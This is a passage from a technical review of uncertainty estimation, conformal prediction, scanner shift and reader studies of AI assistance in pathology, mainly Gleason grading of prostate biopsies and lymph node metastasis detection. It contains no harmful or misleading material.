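Another approach is to ask for the same prediction many times and see how much it varies. In Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, the task was to distinguish two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. The researchers used dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units. Developers often use dropout only in training, but Dolezal and colleagues left it on and ran each tile through the network 30 times. The mean of the 30 outputs was the tile's prediction, and their standard deviation was its uncertainty:

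U(tile) = √(Σ_j (y_j − mean)² ÷ 30)

Dolezal and colleagues then chose the uncertainty cut-off that best separated correct from incorrect tile predictions. They calculated a slide's uncertainty as the average uncertainty of the tiles below this cut-off, and used a second cut-off to sort slides into high and low confidence. They fixed their cut-offs on the training data. Earlier studies had often picked theirs after seeing the validation results, which makes a method look better than it is.

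On patients from other institutions, the ordinary model was right 85.3% of the time, while the high-confidence predictions were right 97.5% of the time. At a third institution, the Mayo Clinic, the figures were 94.1% and 100%. Predictions labeled "high confidence" were therefore more reliable, even on slides from new places. But the label mostly gave reassurance where pathologists need it least, since nearly all the high-confidence tiles reviewed by two pathologists showed clear, textbook features.

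The method did worse on tumours that were neither type. Both of the model's possible answers were wrong for the 4,015 slides of these tumours, but it still made high-confidence predictions on 862 of them (21%). Thirty runs of one network share the same training and the same two answers, so they can make the same mistake.

Using several different models should catch more of these errors. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Foundation Models Disagree*, combined five foundation models and treated their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. They argue that the usual method, averaging the models' probabilities, hides the cases that deserve caution. Suppose three models give cancer a probability of 0.95 and two give it 0.05. The average is 0.59, the same as if all five had given 0.59.

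The CALIFUSE system scores both how confident the leading models are and how consistent the evidence is across parts of the slide. Across seven tasks, including classifying brain tumours and kidney cancers, its scores separated right from wrong predictions better than the best single model or simple averaging did. It had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on six of the seven.

The result is still a single number, so different situations can produce the same score. If every part of the slide gave the same probabilities as the whole, CALIFUSE's formula would return 0.86 for five models that all give 0.95, and 0.51 both for the three-to-two split and for five models that all give 0.59. Both 0.51 scores call for caution, but a pathologist might react differently to three predictions of cancer and two of benign tissue than to five uncertain predictions. A score of 0.51 does not mean a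 51% chance of being right, and Shen and colleagues note that displays that need literal probabilities may require a further calibration step.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces the percentage with a list of labels. The method works with any classifier, and a simple version for Gleason grading has these steps:

1. Set aside 99 slides that the model did not train on, each with a reference grade.
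2. For each one, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the reference grade. A high score means the model found the correct answer unlikely.
3. Choose the share of errors to allow, α. Here it is 10%.
4. Sort the scores and take the one in position ⌈(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10)⌉ = 90, counting from the smallest. This is the cut-off.
5. For a new slide, display every grade whose score is at or below the cut-off.

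Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.70, so the display includes every grade the model gives a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives 0.48 to group 2, 0.38 to group 3 and little to the others, the pathologist sees "group 2 or 3". If it gives 0.90 to group 2, the pathologist sees "group 2" alone. If it spreads its probabilities so evenly that no grade reaches 0.30, the set is empty, which often means the slide is unlike the training slides.

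The method works because of a simple argument about ranks. If the new slide comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible positions among them. In 90 of those positions, it is no higher than the cut-off, and the set contains the correct grade. This gives the guarantee:

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

The probabilities going in don't have to be calibrated. A poor model simply produces longer lists.

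The guarantee is an average over slides, so the success rate may not be 90% for grade group 3, for difficult slides, or for the slide on the screen. It is also an average over different possible sets of 99 slides. The cut-off from any one set typically has a true success rate within about three percentage points of 90%, and that rate can be below 90%. In Mehmood and colleagues' test on blood cells, the success rates were 94.2%, 89.7% and 79.7%, slightly below the targets of 95%, 90% and 80%.

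Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) applied the method to prostate biopsies in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*. They trained a model on biopsies from a Swedish screening trial, set aside 837 for the conformal step and tested it on 794 from other men in the trial. They set the confidence level for cancer detection at 99.9%. The rule in step 4 requires at least 999 set-aside slides for an allowance of 0.1%, so their 99.9% is best read as approximate.

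The model alone made 14 errors. Conformal prediction reduced that to one, but for 175 biopsies (22%) the prediction set contained both "benign" and "cancer". The model's best guess must have been right on at least 161 of those 175, because it made only 14 errors overall. A pathologist who sees "benign or cancer" therefore shouldn't conclude that the model's best guess is no better than chance.

Grading was much harder. At a confidence level of 80%, the set contained only the correct grade for 132 of the 354 cancers, and the correct grade plus others for 153. For the remaining 69 (19%), the set was wrong or empty, which is within the 20% error rate that this confidence level allows. The sets were longest in groups 2 and 3, where the decision about treatment can be most delicate. Only 8 of 62 cancers in group 2 and 3 of 31 in group 3 got a single correct grade.

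Olsson and colleagues also tested the system on the 87 biopsies that 23 experts had graded for the study by Egevad and colleagues. At the 80% confidence level, the system's sets of predicted grades included 83% of the experts' individual votes, and at 67% they included 65%. Sets with more than one grade usually had two. Olsson and colleagues argue that such a set reflects the real uncertainty better than one pathologist's single grade does. The vote counts support this, but these totals can't show whether the sets were largest for the biopsies the experts disagreed on most.

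Conformal prediction also reduced errors on unusual tissue. On 179 biopsies with rare cancers or benign tissue that resembles cancer, the model alone made 44 errors, compared with three when conformal prediction was added. But none of the 108 benign biopsies was labeled only "benign". For 106 of them, the prediction set contained both "benign" and "cancer", which left the diagnosis open. The set contained only "cancer" for the other two, which showed Cowper's glands, a normal structure near the prostate.

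### When the scanner or laboratory changes

Calibration and conformal prediction both use old slides to predict how often the software will be right on new ones. Scanners differ in colour, sharpness and compression, and laboratories differ in how thickly they cut tissue and how strongly they stain it. Suppose a new scanner makes paler images and the model gives the correct grades lower probabilities. If only 75% of new slides score below the old conformal cut-off, the prediction sets will contain the correct grade 75% of the time, while the screen still shows 90%.

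Olsson and colleagues showed this by training the system on images from one brand of scanner and testing it on 449 slides, each scanned on both that brand and another. The guarantee held on the familiar scanner, but on the other scanner the system made more errors than allowed at every confidence level. The guarantee also failed on slides from two other laboratories. The researchers could detect the mismatch from 49 slides for the new scanner and 10 to 12 for the new laboratories, so a hospital could check for it with a small sample before showing the sets to pathologists.

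A different mix of patients can break the guarantee even if the images look the same, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows. Suppose the sets contain the correct label for 95% of benign slides and 75% of cancers. The overall figure is 90% in a laboratory where three quarters of slides are benign, but falls to 80% in a referral centre where three quarters are cancers. Setting a separate cut-off for each label solves this problem. When the images themselves change, developers can give more weight to the old slides that most resemble the new ones, but the guarantee then holds only approximately because the weights are estimates (*COMPASS*, 2025).

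Newer foundation models still have this problem. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, scanned 384 breast cancer slides on five scanners and compared 14 networks. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) mostly stayed similar across scanners, but the calibration shifted, and none of the networks was reliably robust. AUC can stay the same when calibration shifts because it depends only on the order of the scores. If two slides score 0.9 and 0.6 on one scanner and 0.6 and 0.3 on another, the order is the same, but the second slide has gone from "probably positive" to "probably negative". *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) also reports weaknesses in all 20 models tested.

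The size of the effect varies a lot. *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners* (2023) describes prostate software that, at its usual cut-off, found only 51.8% of cancers at one Norwegian hospital. Correcting the scanner's colours with a reference slide raised this to 90.4%, but only modestly changed how well the software ranked the slides.

By contrast, *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) found that three models gave most slides the same grade group on three scanners, with average weighted kappas of 0.91 to 0.96 between scanners. Most grade changes were a single step, such as from group 2 to group 3. But a grade can stay the same while its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55, so stable grades don't show that the displayed confidence is stable.

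Some training methods can reduce calibration error. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* describes one that teaches a model to give the same answer when the staining changes. It lowered the ECE from 0.135 to 0.108 in a simulated test on centres left out of training, and from 0.321 to 0.232 in a test across magnifications. The remaining errors are still large for a number that a pathologist might read as the actual probability of cancer. At the low end they were also unsafe, because the displayed probability was lower than the actual rate of cancer.

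### Confidence for a region

Software can also display confidence for each part of a slide. A score that works well for tiles doesn't automatically work for the whole slide, because a slide has so many tiles. Suppose a benign slide has 10,000 tiles, each with a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

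So software that is right on 99.99% of benign tiles would wrongly flag 63% of benign slides if one suspicious tile were enough to flag a slide. To keep that rate at 5%, it could wrongly flag only about five in every million benign tiles.

In practice, tile errors aren't independent, because neighbouring tiles show similar tissue. If the tiles fell into 100 blocks that were always right or wrong together, the same error rate per tile would produce a false alarm on only 1% of benign slides. Nobody can tell from the tile score alone which case applies. Averaging the tile scores avoids false alarms but can hide a small tumour. If 20 tiles score 0.99 and the other 9,980 score 0.01, the average is 0.012. Developers therefore have to calibrate a slide's confidence score on whole slides. Attention weights can't replace that score, because they only compare tiles within a slide.

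In Gleason grading, the grade can be uncertain even when software has 99% confidence in the pattern it assigns to every tile. This could happen if patterns 3 and 4 cover almost equal areas, so that changing a few tiles would turn 3+4 into 4+3. On another slide, the software might have low confidence in many tiles along the edge of a tumour without any effect on the grade.

The 2020 account *Communicating Model Uncertainty Over Space*, from PAIR, a Google group that designs ways for people to use AI, describes attempts to show pathologists this regional confidence. Google's prostate model gave each tile a probability for benign tissue and for patterns 3, 4 and 5. The standard coloured outlines made a tile with 0.96 for pattern 5 look identical to one with 0.61 for pattern 5 and 0.36 for pattern 4.

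The designers tried fading the colour of uncertain tiles, which pathologists found easier to read than shrinking them. Pathologists disliked small bar charts showing all four probabilities, and one called them "nauseating". When the model was unsure, they were most interested in its second choice. If that choice matched their own first impression, they trusted the model more on later slides, though this doesn't show that they graded better.

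Pathologists enjoyed exploring the displays but doubted they would use them in daily work, because the colours covered the tissue they had to grade. When the designers outlined the uncertain areas instead, pathologists weren't sure what to do with the outlines. The outlines were also fragmented, because uncertainty tended to be concentrated along the borders between patterns. Getting the exact border right matters much less than catching an area of poorly formed glands. Pathologists also talk about uncertainty in terms of glands and regions, not tiles.

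A model can also be uncertain about an area for different reasons, which call for different responses. When Dolezal and colleagues had pathologists review groups of low-confidence tiles, one group contained tumour with ambiguous features, while another contained mostly normal lung and supporting tissue. A map that gave both groups the same "uncertain" colour would direct a pathologist to irrelevant tissue as well as tissue worth a second look.

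### How confidence displays affect decisions

No published experiment appears to have varied only the confidence display pathologists see while keeping the AI's predictions and other displays the same. Studies usually add several things at once. For example, in *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), readers who used the breast cancer system saw a probability together with a heatmap.

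The closest evidence comes from Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues. Eight pathologists graded 115 laryngeal biopsies with and without AI, in random order and at least two weeks apart. With AI, they saw the predicted grade, a confidence percentage, a "high" or "low" label and an optional heatmap. On slides with high-confidence predictions, their average agreement with the reference (linear weighted kappa) was 0.73 without AI and 0.81 with it. On low-confidence slides, it was 0.52 without AI and 0.53 with it.

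Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues say that the score guided the pathologists, but the same result could appear with the score hidden, because high-confidence predictions are more often right and following them therefore helps more. Testing this would require a third round in which pathologists saw the same predictions and heatmaps without the score.

The errors suggest that a low score doesn't reliably make pathologists more cautious. In 19 assisted readings, both the AI and the pathologist missed an invasive carcinoma. These readings involved only six slides, all with low confidence scores. In five of the readings, the pathologist had diagnosed the carcinoma correctly without AI. The researchers conclude that less experienced readers ignored the score, and propose a pop-up warning. Their explanation is plausible, but the low scores may also have prevented other errors that the researchers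 had no way to count.

Studies of readers other than pathologists suggest that displaying AI confidence has mixed effects. In the breast cancer study *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), low displayed confidence made participants less likely to agree with the AI and slower to decide. High displayed confidence didn't significantly change agreement, but accuracy was slightly lower, possibly because participants relied too much on advice that was right about 80% of the time. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, showing clinicians the classifier's certainty alongside its explanations hardly affected their confidence in their own diagnoses.

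Better calibration may not change behaviour by itself. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) found that showing laypeople calibrated uncertainty instead of raw model confidence did not significantly improve how they relied on the AI. Pathologists might do better, since they can compare the number with the tissue, but they would need a way to learn what a given score has meant on their own laboratory's slides.

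## AI assistance in Gleason grading

Researchers can test grading software alone, by comparing its grades with an expert panel's, or with pathologists, by comparing how they grade with and without it. They can measure what an overlay or a confidence score adds only by keeping the predictions the same and changing just that part of the display. Several studies have measured how pathologists grade prostate biopsies with AI, but they introduced the whole display at once, so their results apply to all its parts combined.

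### How well the software grades alone

Current software agrees with pathologists about as well as pathologists agree with each other. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) compared a model with three pathologists on each of two sets of biopsies, using quadratically weighted kappa. In one set, the individual pathologists' average agreement with the others was 0.57, 0.64 and 0.67, and the model's average agreement with them was 0.62. In the other set, the pathologists' averages were between 0.90 and 0.94, and the model's was 0.90. Because the model was the same, the gap between 0.62 and 0.90 came from the biopsies and the people who graded them, which is a good reason not to compare kappas from different studies directly.

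In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, three models and three pathologists graded 59 slides without seeing each other's grades. The paper calls the AI grading "indistinguishable" from the pathologists' because the models agreed with the pathologists about as well as the pathologists agreed among themselves. But with only 59 slides, the 95% confidence interval for agreement between pathologists ran from 0.64 to 0.91, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

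Tests like these don't show whether software helps pathologists, even when it is designed to. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* describes software that colours Gleason patterns on the slide and suggests a grade group. In a test set of 150 slides, the software flagged all 109 cancers, while the consensus of 11 pathologists missed two. The software correctly identified 38 of the 41 benign slides, and the pathologists identified 39. The pathologists worked without the software, so the study didn't measure how using it would affect their performance.

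### The first reader study

In a reader study, pathologists diagnose the same or similar cases with and without AI. Bulten and colleagues believed their study, published in 2020, was the first to do this for tumour grading.

The 14 readers were 11 pathologists and three trainees from eight countries. They had already graded 100 biopsies for an earlier project. At least three months later, they graded them again, mixed with 60 new ones, this time with AI assistance. The screen showed the plain biopsy next to a copy with the software's coloured outlines, and the readers also saw its numerical results. They had no training with the system, no time limit for each case and no access to their earlier grades.

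Six months after the main experiment, 12 of the 14 participants took part in another, using the 87 difficult biopsies that international experts had graded in 2015. As before, the participants graded the biopsies first without AI, then with AI two weeks later.

| Quadratically weighted kappa | Readers without AI (median) | Readers with AI (median) | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with three specialists, 100 biopsies | 0.799 | 0.872 | 0.854 |
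| Agreement with international experts, 87 biopsies | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.748 |

In the main experiment, almost all the gains went to readers who had scored lower than the software without assistance. Nine of those ten readers improved, while none of the four who had scored higher than it did, although no reader's kappa fell by more than 0.013. The largest gains were among readers with less than 15 years' experience. On the more difficult biopsies, 11 of the 12 readers improved, and experience made no clear difference.

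Some of this pattern would have appeared even if the AI had been useless. A reader's score on 100 biopsies depends partly on luck, so readers with low or high scores the first time tend to score closer to the average the second time. But luck wouldn't be expected to raise the group's median or bring the readers' scores closer together. The middle half of the scores covered a range of 0.113 without AI and 0.073 with it.

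The readers didn't simply copy the software either, or they would all have scored 0.854. Five scored below that even with the software's answer in front of them, so they would have done better by copying it.

Bulten and colleagues call the result a synergy because the assisted readers outperformed both the unassisted readers and the software. The evidence is weaker in the main experiment, where the median reader beat the software by only 0.018. On the 60 new biopsies, the difference was 0.005. The evidence is stronger on the difficult biopsies, where ten of the 12 assisted readers outscored the software. Bulten and colleagues had not adjusted the software, which came from one Dutch hospital, for slides from a different laboratory and scanner, so the readers probably had more of its mistakes to correct.

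Agreement among the fourteen readers also rose, from 0.737 to 0.859. This is a practical benefit if a patient's grade then depends less on who reads the biopsy. But it isn't separate evidence of accuracy, because readers who see the same suggestion will tend to agree more whether or not the suggestion is right.

The main weakness of the study is that all the readers graded without AI first. By the second round, they had more practice with grading on a screen, and some may have remembered particular biopsies. Bulten and colleagues included the 60 new biopsies to check for this. The assisted readers scored 0.910 on them, higher than on the biopsies they had already seen, which suggests that memory didn't matter much. But the new biopsies were easier for the software, and nobody graded them without AI, so they can't show how much the AI helped.

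Eight of the 14 readers didn't expect the AI to have improved their grades, and only two thought it had. Three said they hadn't used it. Among the other 11, the median rose from 0.754 without AI to 0.870 with it. Their median without AI was lower than the full group's 0.799, so the three who ignored the AI were mostly among the stronger readers.

The readers rated the gland overlay as the most useful part of the display and the overall grade group as the least useful. Bulten and colleagues note that the grade group was redundant because it follows directly from the Gleason score on the same screen. The overlay also gives pathologists something to check against the tissue. But these ratings don't show which part of the display changed anyone's grade. A reader who preferred the overlay could still have switched from group 3 to group 2 because of the software's grade group.

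### A study that balanced the order

*Evaluation of the Use of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Pathologist Assessment* (Nagpal, Foote and colleagues, 2020) accounted for the order in which pathologists graded with and without AI. Twenty general pathologists graded 240 biopsies, one per patient, from two US laboratories. The researchers randomly assigned the pathologists to two groups. One group graded the first ten biopsies with AI while the other graded them without it, and the groups swapped after every ten. At least four weeks later, each pathologist regraded every biopsy under the opposite condition.

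With this arrangement, practice and memory should help the assisted and unassisted readings about equally. The reference grade was the majority opinion of specialists in urological pathology. The pathologists matched it in 69.7% of readings without AI and 75.3% with AI, a gain of 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 7.9). For the average pathologist, that is about 13 more matching grades out of 240. On grade group 1 biopsies, agreement rose from 72.3% to 78.5% with AI.

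AI assistance was also associated with better tumour detection, closer agreement between pathologists and shorter average review times. Pathologists reported more confidence in their assisted grades, although about a quarter of these still differed from the specialists' opinion.

Of the studies of assisted grading described here, this one gives the strongest evidence that AI caused an improvement, but it can't show which part of the tool was responsible. The pathologists had either all of Google's prostate software or none of it, so the 5.6-point improvement can't be attributed to the coloured outlines that marked predicted Gleason patterns.

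Both of these early studies also left out much of the context of a hospital diagnosis. The pathologists graded one biopsy per patient, and their grades didn't affect anyone's treatment. Bulten and colleagues told the participating pathologists not to consult colleagues. In a hospital, a pathologist who disagrees with the software can order a stain or ask someone else, and these options turned out to be very important.

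### Reports that changed after AI in English hospitals

In Articulate Pro, the English study by Browning and colleagues, pathologists used Paige Prostate for 1,049 of the 1,613 cases. The ISRCTN registry lists it as an observational study of consecutive groups of patients and a service evaluation, not a clinical trial. The study did not randomly assign patients to have their cases read with or without AI. Paige helped design the study and write the paper but took no part in analysing the data.

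In the second-read phase at two of the hospitals, pathologists changed 21 of 386 reports after seeing the AI output. They changed the grade group in 19 reports, raising it in 12 and lowering it in seven. The other two reports would have been benign. One was changed to a small grade group 1 cancer, and the other to an inconclusive diagnosis between benign and cancer.

Panels of doctors at the two hospitals judged that five of the 21 changes could have affected the patient's care:

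- One man moved from group 3 to group 2, which made active surveillance an option.
- Another moved from group 2 to group 3, which ruled surveillance out, and he had his prostate removed.
- A third moved from group 3 to group 4, which made treatment more likely than watchful waiting.
- The man with the newly found cancer went on active surveillance.
- The man with the inconclusive diagnosis had his PSA monitored, with a lower threshold for another biopsy.

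Five out of 386 is 1.3%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3%.

In the study's table of individual cases, the final grade matched a second pathologist's opinion in 18 of the 19 grade changes and the software's grade in only nine, so the pathologists were not simply accepting the software's advice when they changed these reports. In two cases, the first pathologist had chosen group 3 and the software group 4, but the second pathologist's grade and the final grade were both group 2. The software's grade was further from the final grade than the first pathologist's was, but the disagreement between them still led to a change.

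The study's design required the second opinions. The pathologist had to order a stain or consult a colleague after disagreeing with the software about whether the patient had any suspicious tissue or about the highest grade group, unless the disagreement was only between groups 4 and 5. At the two hospitals, 142 of the 386 cases needed this extra review. Before one of these hospitals used AI, only 8% of its cases had a further opinion.

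The second-read phase introduced AI output and many more second reviews at the same time. Experts often disagree by one grade group, so colleagues would probably have changed some reports even if the hospital had picked 142 cases at random without using the software. The AI may be valuable because it picks better cases for review than chance would. To measure that, researchers would need a comparison group in which colleagues reviewed the same number of cases without AI.

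It is also hard to say whether all 21 changes were improvements, because the second pathologist could see both the first pathologist's opinion and the AI output, and no independent panel decided who was right. Browning and colleagues estimate that nationwide use could improve reports for 3,000 to 5,000 UK patients a year, but they count every changed report as an improvement.

The final reports were also the standard for judging the software, which makes its accuracy figures hard to interpret. At these two hospitals, the same software flagged 22 of 65 benign cases in the second-read phase but only 13 of 101 in the concurrent phase, when pathologists could see the flags from the start. Browning and colleagues suspect the difference arose because there were few benign cases, although a gap this large would be unusual by chance alone. Seeing a flag could also have made pathologists more willing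 to call a case suspicious, which would turn false alarms into correct ones, but this explanation doesn't fit well either because the overall share of cancer and inconclusive diagnoses didn't rise.

### How far pathologists and the software agreed

Before the pathologists saw the AI output, their highest grade group matched the software's in 117 of 183 cancers at one hospital (kappa 0.51) and 50 of 98 at the other (kappa 0.38). These kappas are lower than the 0.872 in the study by Bulten and colleagues, but they appear to be unweighted, so a disagreement between groups 2 and 3 counts as much as one between groups 1 and 5. Most disagreements were by one group, and the grades were further apart in 13 cancers at each hospital.

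The software also had to match the highest grade across all of a patient's slides, which is harder than grading one biopsy because a single overgraded slide can raise the patient's overall result. In 14 of the 19 cases where the grade eventually changed, the software's grade was higher than the pathologist's original one.

Browning and colleagues say this agreement is similar to what might be expected between pathologists, citing typical kappas of 0.4 to 0.5 for general pathologists and 0.6 to 0.7 for urological specialists. But the pathologists in Articulate Pro were all specialists, and their kappa with each other was 0.63 in a grading exercise at the start of the study. The exercise used different cases, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the software agreed with these pathologists less than they agreed with each other.

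By the end of the study, six of the eight pathologists who answered the survey felt that the software's grades were in line with their own in most cases. Browning and colleagues suggest that confidence grew with experience. The pathologists' own opinions may also have moved towards the software's once they could see its grades from the start. Three were concerned that the AI might influence their grading, three were not, and two were neutral. The overall distribution of grades didn't change significantly between the phase without AI and the concurrent phase. This makes a general shift upwards or downwards less likely, but changes in individual patients could have cancelled out.

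All eight pathologists surveyed said they would use the software if it were available, seven of them for every case. They found it most useful when it flagged nothing and so supported a benign diagnosis. They were less positive about its grading; five found the Gleason output easy to interpret, and two disagreed. These were experienced pathologists who had chosen to take part in an AI study, so others may be less enthusiastic.

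### Fewer stains and faster reports

Pathologists requested immunohistochemistry in far fewer cases during the concurrent phase than before AI. Browning and colleagues adjusted for the mix of diagnoses because inconclusive cases need the stain much more often than others. After adjustment, the odds of a request fell by 50%, 57% and 67% at the three hospitals.

A fall this large at all three hospitals is unlikely to be due to chance, but other changes over time could have contributed. At one hospital, only two of the four pathologists in the concurrent phase also took part in the earlier one. The staff were the same at the other two, so the AI is a more convincing explanation there.

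Ordering fewer stains saves money and laboratory time if the extra stains were unnecessary, but it could be harmful if a pathologist skipped a needed stain because the slide wasn't flagged. The share of patients with each diagnosis didn't change significantly, which makes a large effect less likely. That comparison wouldn't reveal a handful of missed cancers, though, and the study didn't follow patients for long enough to find them.

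After adjustment for diagnosis, the average time from the laboratory receiving the tissue to the pathologist signing the report fell by 30 hours at one hospital. It fell by 29 hours at a second, but that hospital had fewer cases and the drop could have been due to chance. The time did not clearly change at the third, where a second pathologist reviews every case and reports have to be ready for a scheduled meeting.

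### The Dutch study

*Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection* (2026) followed 130 consecutive cases at two Dutch hospitals between January and June 2025. One of three specialist pathologists graded each biopsy entry without AI, the Paige software analysed it, and the pathologist then assessed it again with AI.

The grade changed in 30 of 182 entries with cancer, or 16.5%. Twenty-four changes were by one grade group and six were by two. Eleven were between groups 1 and 2, whereas no change in Articulate Pro moved a patient between group 1 and a higher group. The pathologists gave different answers about whether cancer was present for only four of 283 entries, all involving group 1 tumours. Their confidence in their grading rose from "confident" to "high confidence".

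According to the abstract, AI may help ensure more accurate patient management, but the study design can't show whether AI made grading more accurate. The reference standard was the pathologist's own grade without AI, so every unassisted grade counted as correct and every change as a mistake. An outside panel grading the same 30 entries might have found that all the changes were improvements, or that half of them made the grade worse. The rise in confidence doesn't show that the changes were improvements, because a pathologist can feel more certain after changing a correct grade to a wrong one.

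The study also did not include a second grading without AI for comparison. Pathologists sometimes change their minds when they grade the same biopsy twice, so the AI may not have caused all 30 changes.

The 16.5% and the 5.4% of reports that changed in Articulate Pro measure different things. The Dutch figure is a share of biopsy entries with cancer, while the Articulate Pro figure is a share of all patients, including those without cancer. A change to one entry may leave the patient's highest grade the same. In Articulate Pro, a disagreement with the software usually led to a stain or a second opinion before the report changed, while the Dutch figure comes from comparing the same pathologist's grades before and after AI.

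### Checking biopsy grades against the removed prostate

Prostates removed at surgery can provide a reference that the AI has not influenced. *Clinical advantages in providing AI assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (2025), a retrospective pilot study, compared pathologists' findings in removed prostates with earlier biopsy diagnoses made with and without Paige Prostate. According to Browning and colleagues' summary, Gleason scores from the AI-assisted biopsies agreed better with those from the removed prostates.

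The removed prostate shows the whole tumour, so it is a more informative reference than another opinion on the same needle cores. But a biopsy can miss the most aggressive part of a tumour, so even a perfect reading of the cores won't always match the grade given after surgery. This reference is also unavailable for men who choose surveillance or radiotherapy.

### What the studies can show about overlays

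| Study | What changed together | Order | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulten and colleagues | Overlay, pattern percentages, Gleason score and grade group | Always without AI first | Specialists who worked without the AI |
| Nagpal and colleagues | The whole assistive tool | Randomised and balanced | Majority opinion of specialists |
| Browning and colleagues, second read | All Paige outputs, plus extra stains and second opinions | Always without AI first | None independent of the AI |
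| Browning and colleagues, concurrent read | All Paige outputs from the start | Earlier patients without AI, later patients with it | None independent of the AI |
| *Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection* | The Paige software as a whole | Always without AI first | The same pathologist's grade without AI |
| *Clinical advantages in providing AI assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* | The Paige software as a whole | Retrospective comparison with and without AI | The removed prostate |

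Randomising the order, as Nagpal and colleagues did, makes it much easier to attribute an improvement to the AI, but it doesn't show which part of the display was responsible. Suppose pathologists working unaided match the specialists on 70% of biopsies, and that this rises to 75% when they see only the software's grade and stays at 75% when they see the overlay as well. The overlay would then have added nothing. If the three figures were 70%, 71% and 75%, the overlay would account for most of the gain. A study that compared unaided reading only with the full display would find the same five-point improvement in both cases.

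The effect of a Gleason overlay is hard to separate from the effect of the software's grade, because the overlay also reveals the grade. A pathologist who sees mostly orange glands and a few yellow ones can work out that the software's grade is probably 4+3, even if the score isn't on the screen. Comparing readings with the overlay to readings without AI would therefore mix the effect of the advice with the effect of showing where it came from. A better experiment would show everyone the software's grade and add the overlay for a random half of the readings.

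Researchers would also need to report results separately for biopsies the software graded correctly and incorrectly. Some of the biopsies that Bulten and colleagues used contained inflammation, which can be hard to tell from pattern 5. If the software mistakes inflammation for pattern 5, red outlines around the inflamed tissue could help a pathologist spot the error, while "grade group 5" alone would not show what went wrong. But the same outlines could also make a wrong answer look precise and well supported, and an average over all biopsies can't distinguish these effects.

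Articulate Pro gave the overlay one specific use. Its rules required pathologists to ignore a higher grade from the software if it came from tissue they considered benign, and the overlay showed them where on the slide the software had found that grade. Browning and colleagues don't report how often pathologists dismissed a grade this way, or how often they were right to do so.

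## AI assistance in finding metastases and in other tasks

An overlay can help more in a search for metastases than in Gleason grading, because the hard part of the search is usually finding the right place to look. The lymph nodes in *Evaluating the Performance of LYDIA* (Kalykakis, Tarampoulous and colleagues, 2026) had an average area of about 60 square millimetres, and a round tumour deposit half a millimetre wide would cover about one three-hundredth of that. An outline around the deposit saves the pathologist most of the searching, and the pathologist can check it by zooming in or ordering an antibody stain that colours tumour cells.

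Outlines help much less when the software finds nothing. An unmarked node is supposed to be free of tumour, but the pathologist can only check that by reading the whole node.

Pathologists sort deposits by size. A macrometastasis is wider than 2 millimetres, and a micrometastasis is between 0.2 and 2 millimetres. Anything smaller counts as isolated tumour cells, which don't add to the number of positive nodes in breast cancer staging.

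### An early test of outlined tumour

Steiner, MacDonald and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes*, tested a Google system called LYNA (LYmph Node Assistant). Six US pathologists, none of them breast specialists, read 70 slides both with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The researchers randomised which condition each reader started with. Of the slides, 24 were negative, 19 had macrometastases, 19 had micrometastases and eight had isolated tumour cells. Three other pathologists set the answer key with the help of antibody stains, which the readers could not order.

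LYNA estimated the chance of tumour in each small square of tissue and outlined the suspicious regions, in cyan for high confidence and green for moderate confidence. The readers learned what the colours meant from five training slides. To limit false alarms, the display showed every cyan region but added green ones only if the total stayed at three outlines or fewer. The designers drew each line 32 micrometres outside the predicted edge of the tumour so it wouldn't cover the tissue the pathologist needed to see.

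With AI, the readers identified micrometastases in 104 of 114 readings (91%), up from 95 (83%) without it. One slide accounted for six misses in each condition, because its tumour cells were scattered and no reader ever called it a micrometastasis. On the other 18 slides, misses fell from 13 to four.

The average reading time for a micrometastasis slide fell from 117 seconds to 61. For macrometastases, it went from 39 seconds to 34, a difference that could be due to chance. These results are consistent with the outlines working by shortening the search, since large deposits are easy to find without them.

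The readers also seem to have checked what the outlines contained. Eight of the 24 negative slides had false outlines, including a cyan one around dead fat tissue. All six readers dismissed all of them, so none of the 48 readings of these slides led to a false diagnosis of cancer.

Readers did worse with AI, however, on one macrometastasis whose cells looked bland and stood out poorly from the normal tissue. Two of the six readers found this tumour without AI, but none reported it when LYNA outlined it in green. The green colour may have encouraged them to dismiss it, although two readings of one slide are far too few to tell.

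The form of the display may affect how much time the assistance saves. In an earlier pilot, Steiner and colleagues showed a heatmap in a separate window beside the slide, and it didn't save as much time. But the pilot used different slides, so the comparison wasn't controlled. No reader saw outlines in a single colour, so the effect of the confidence colours is unknown. Because LYNA marked at least one region on every slide with a metastasis, the study couldn't show what pathologists do when the software misses a tumour completely.

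### The CONFIDENT-B hospital trial

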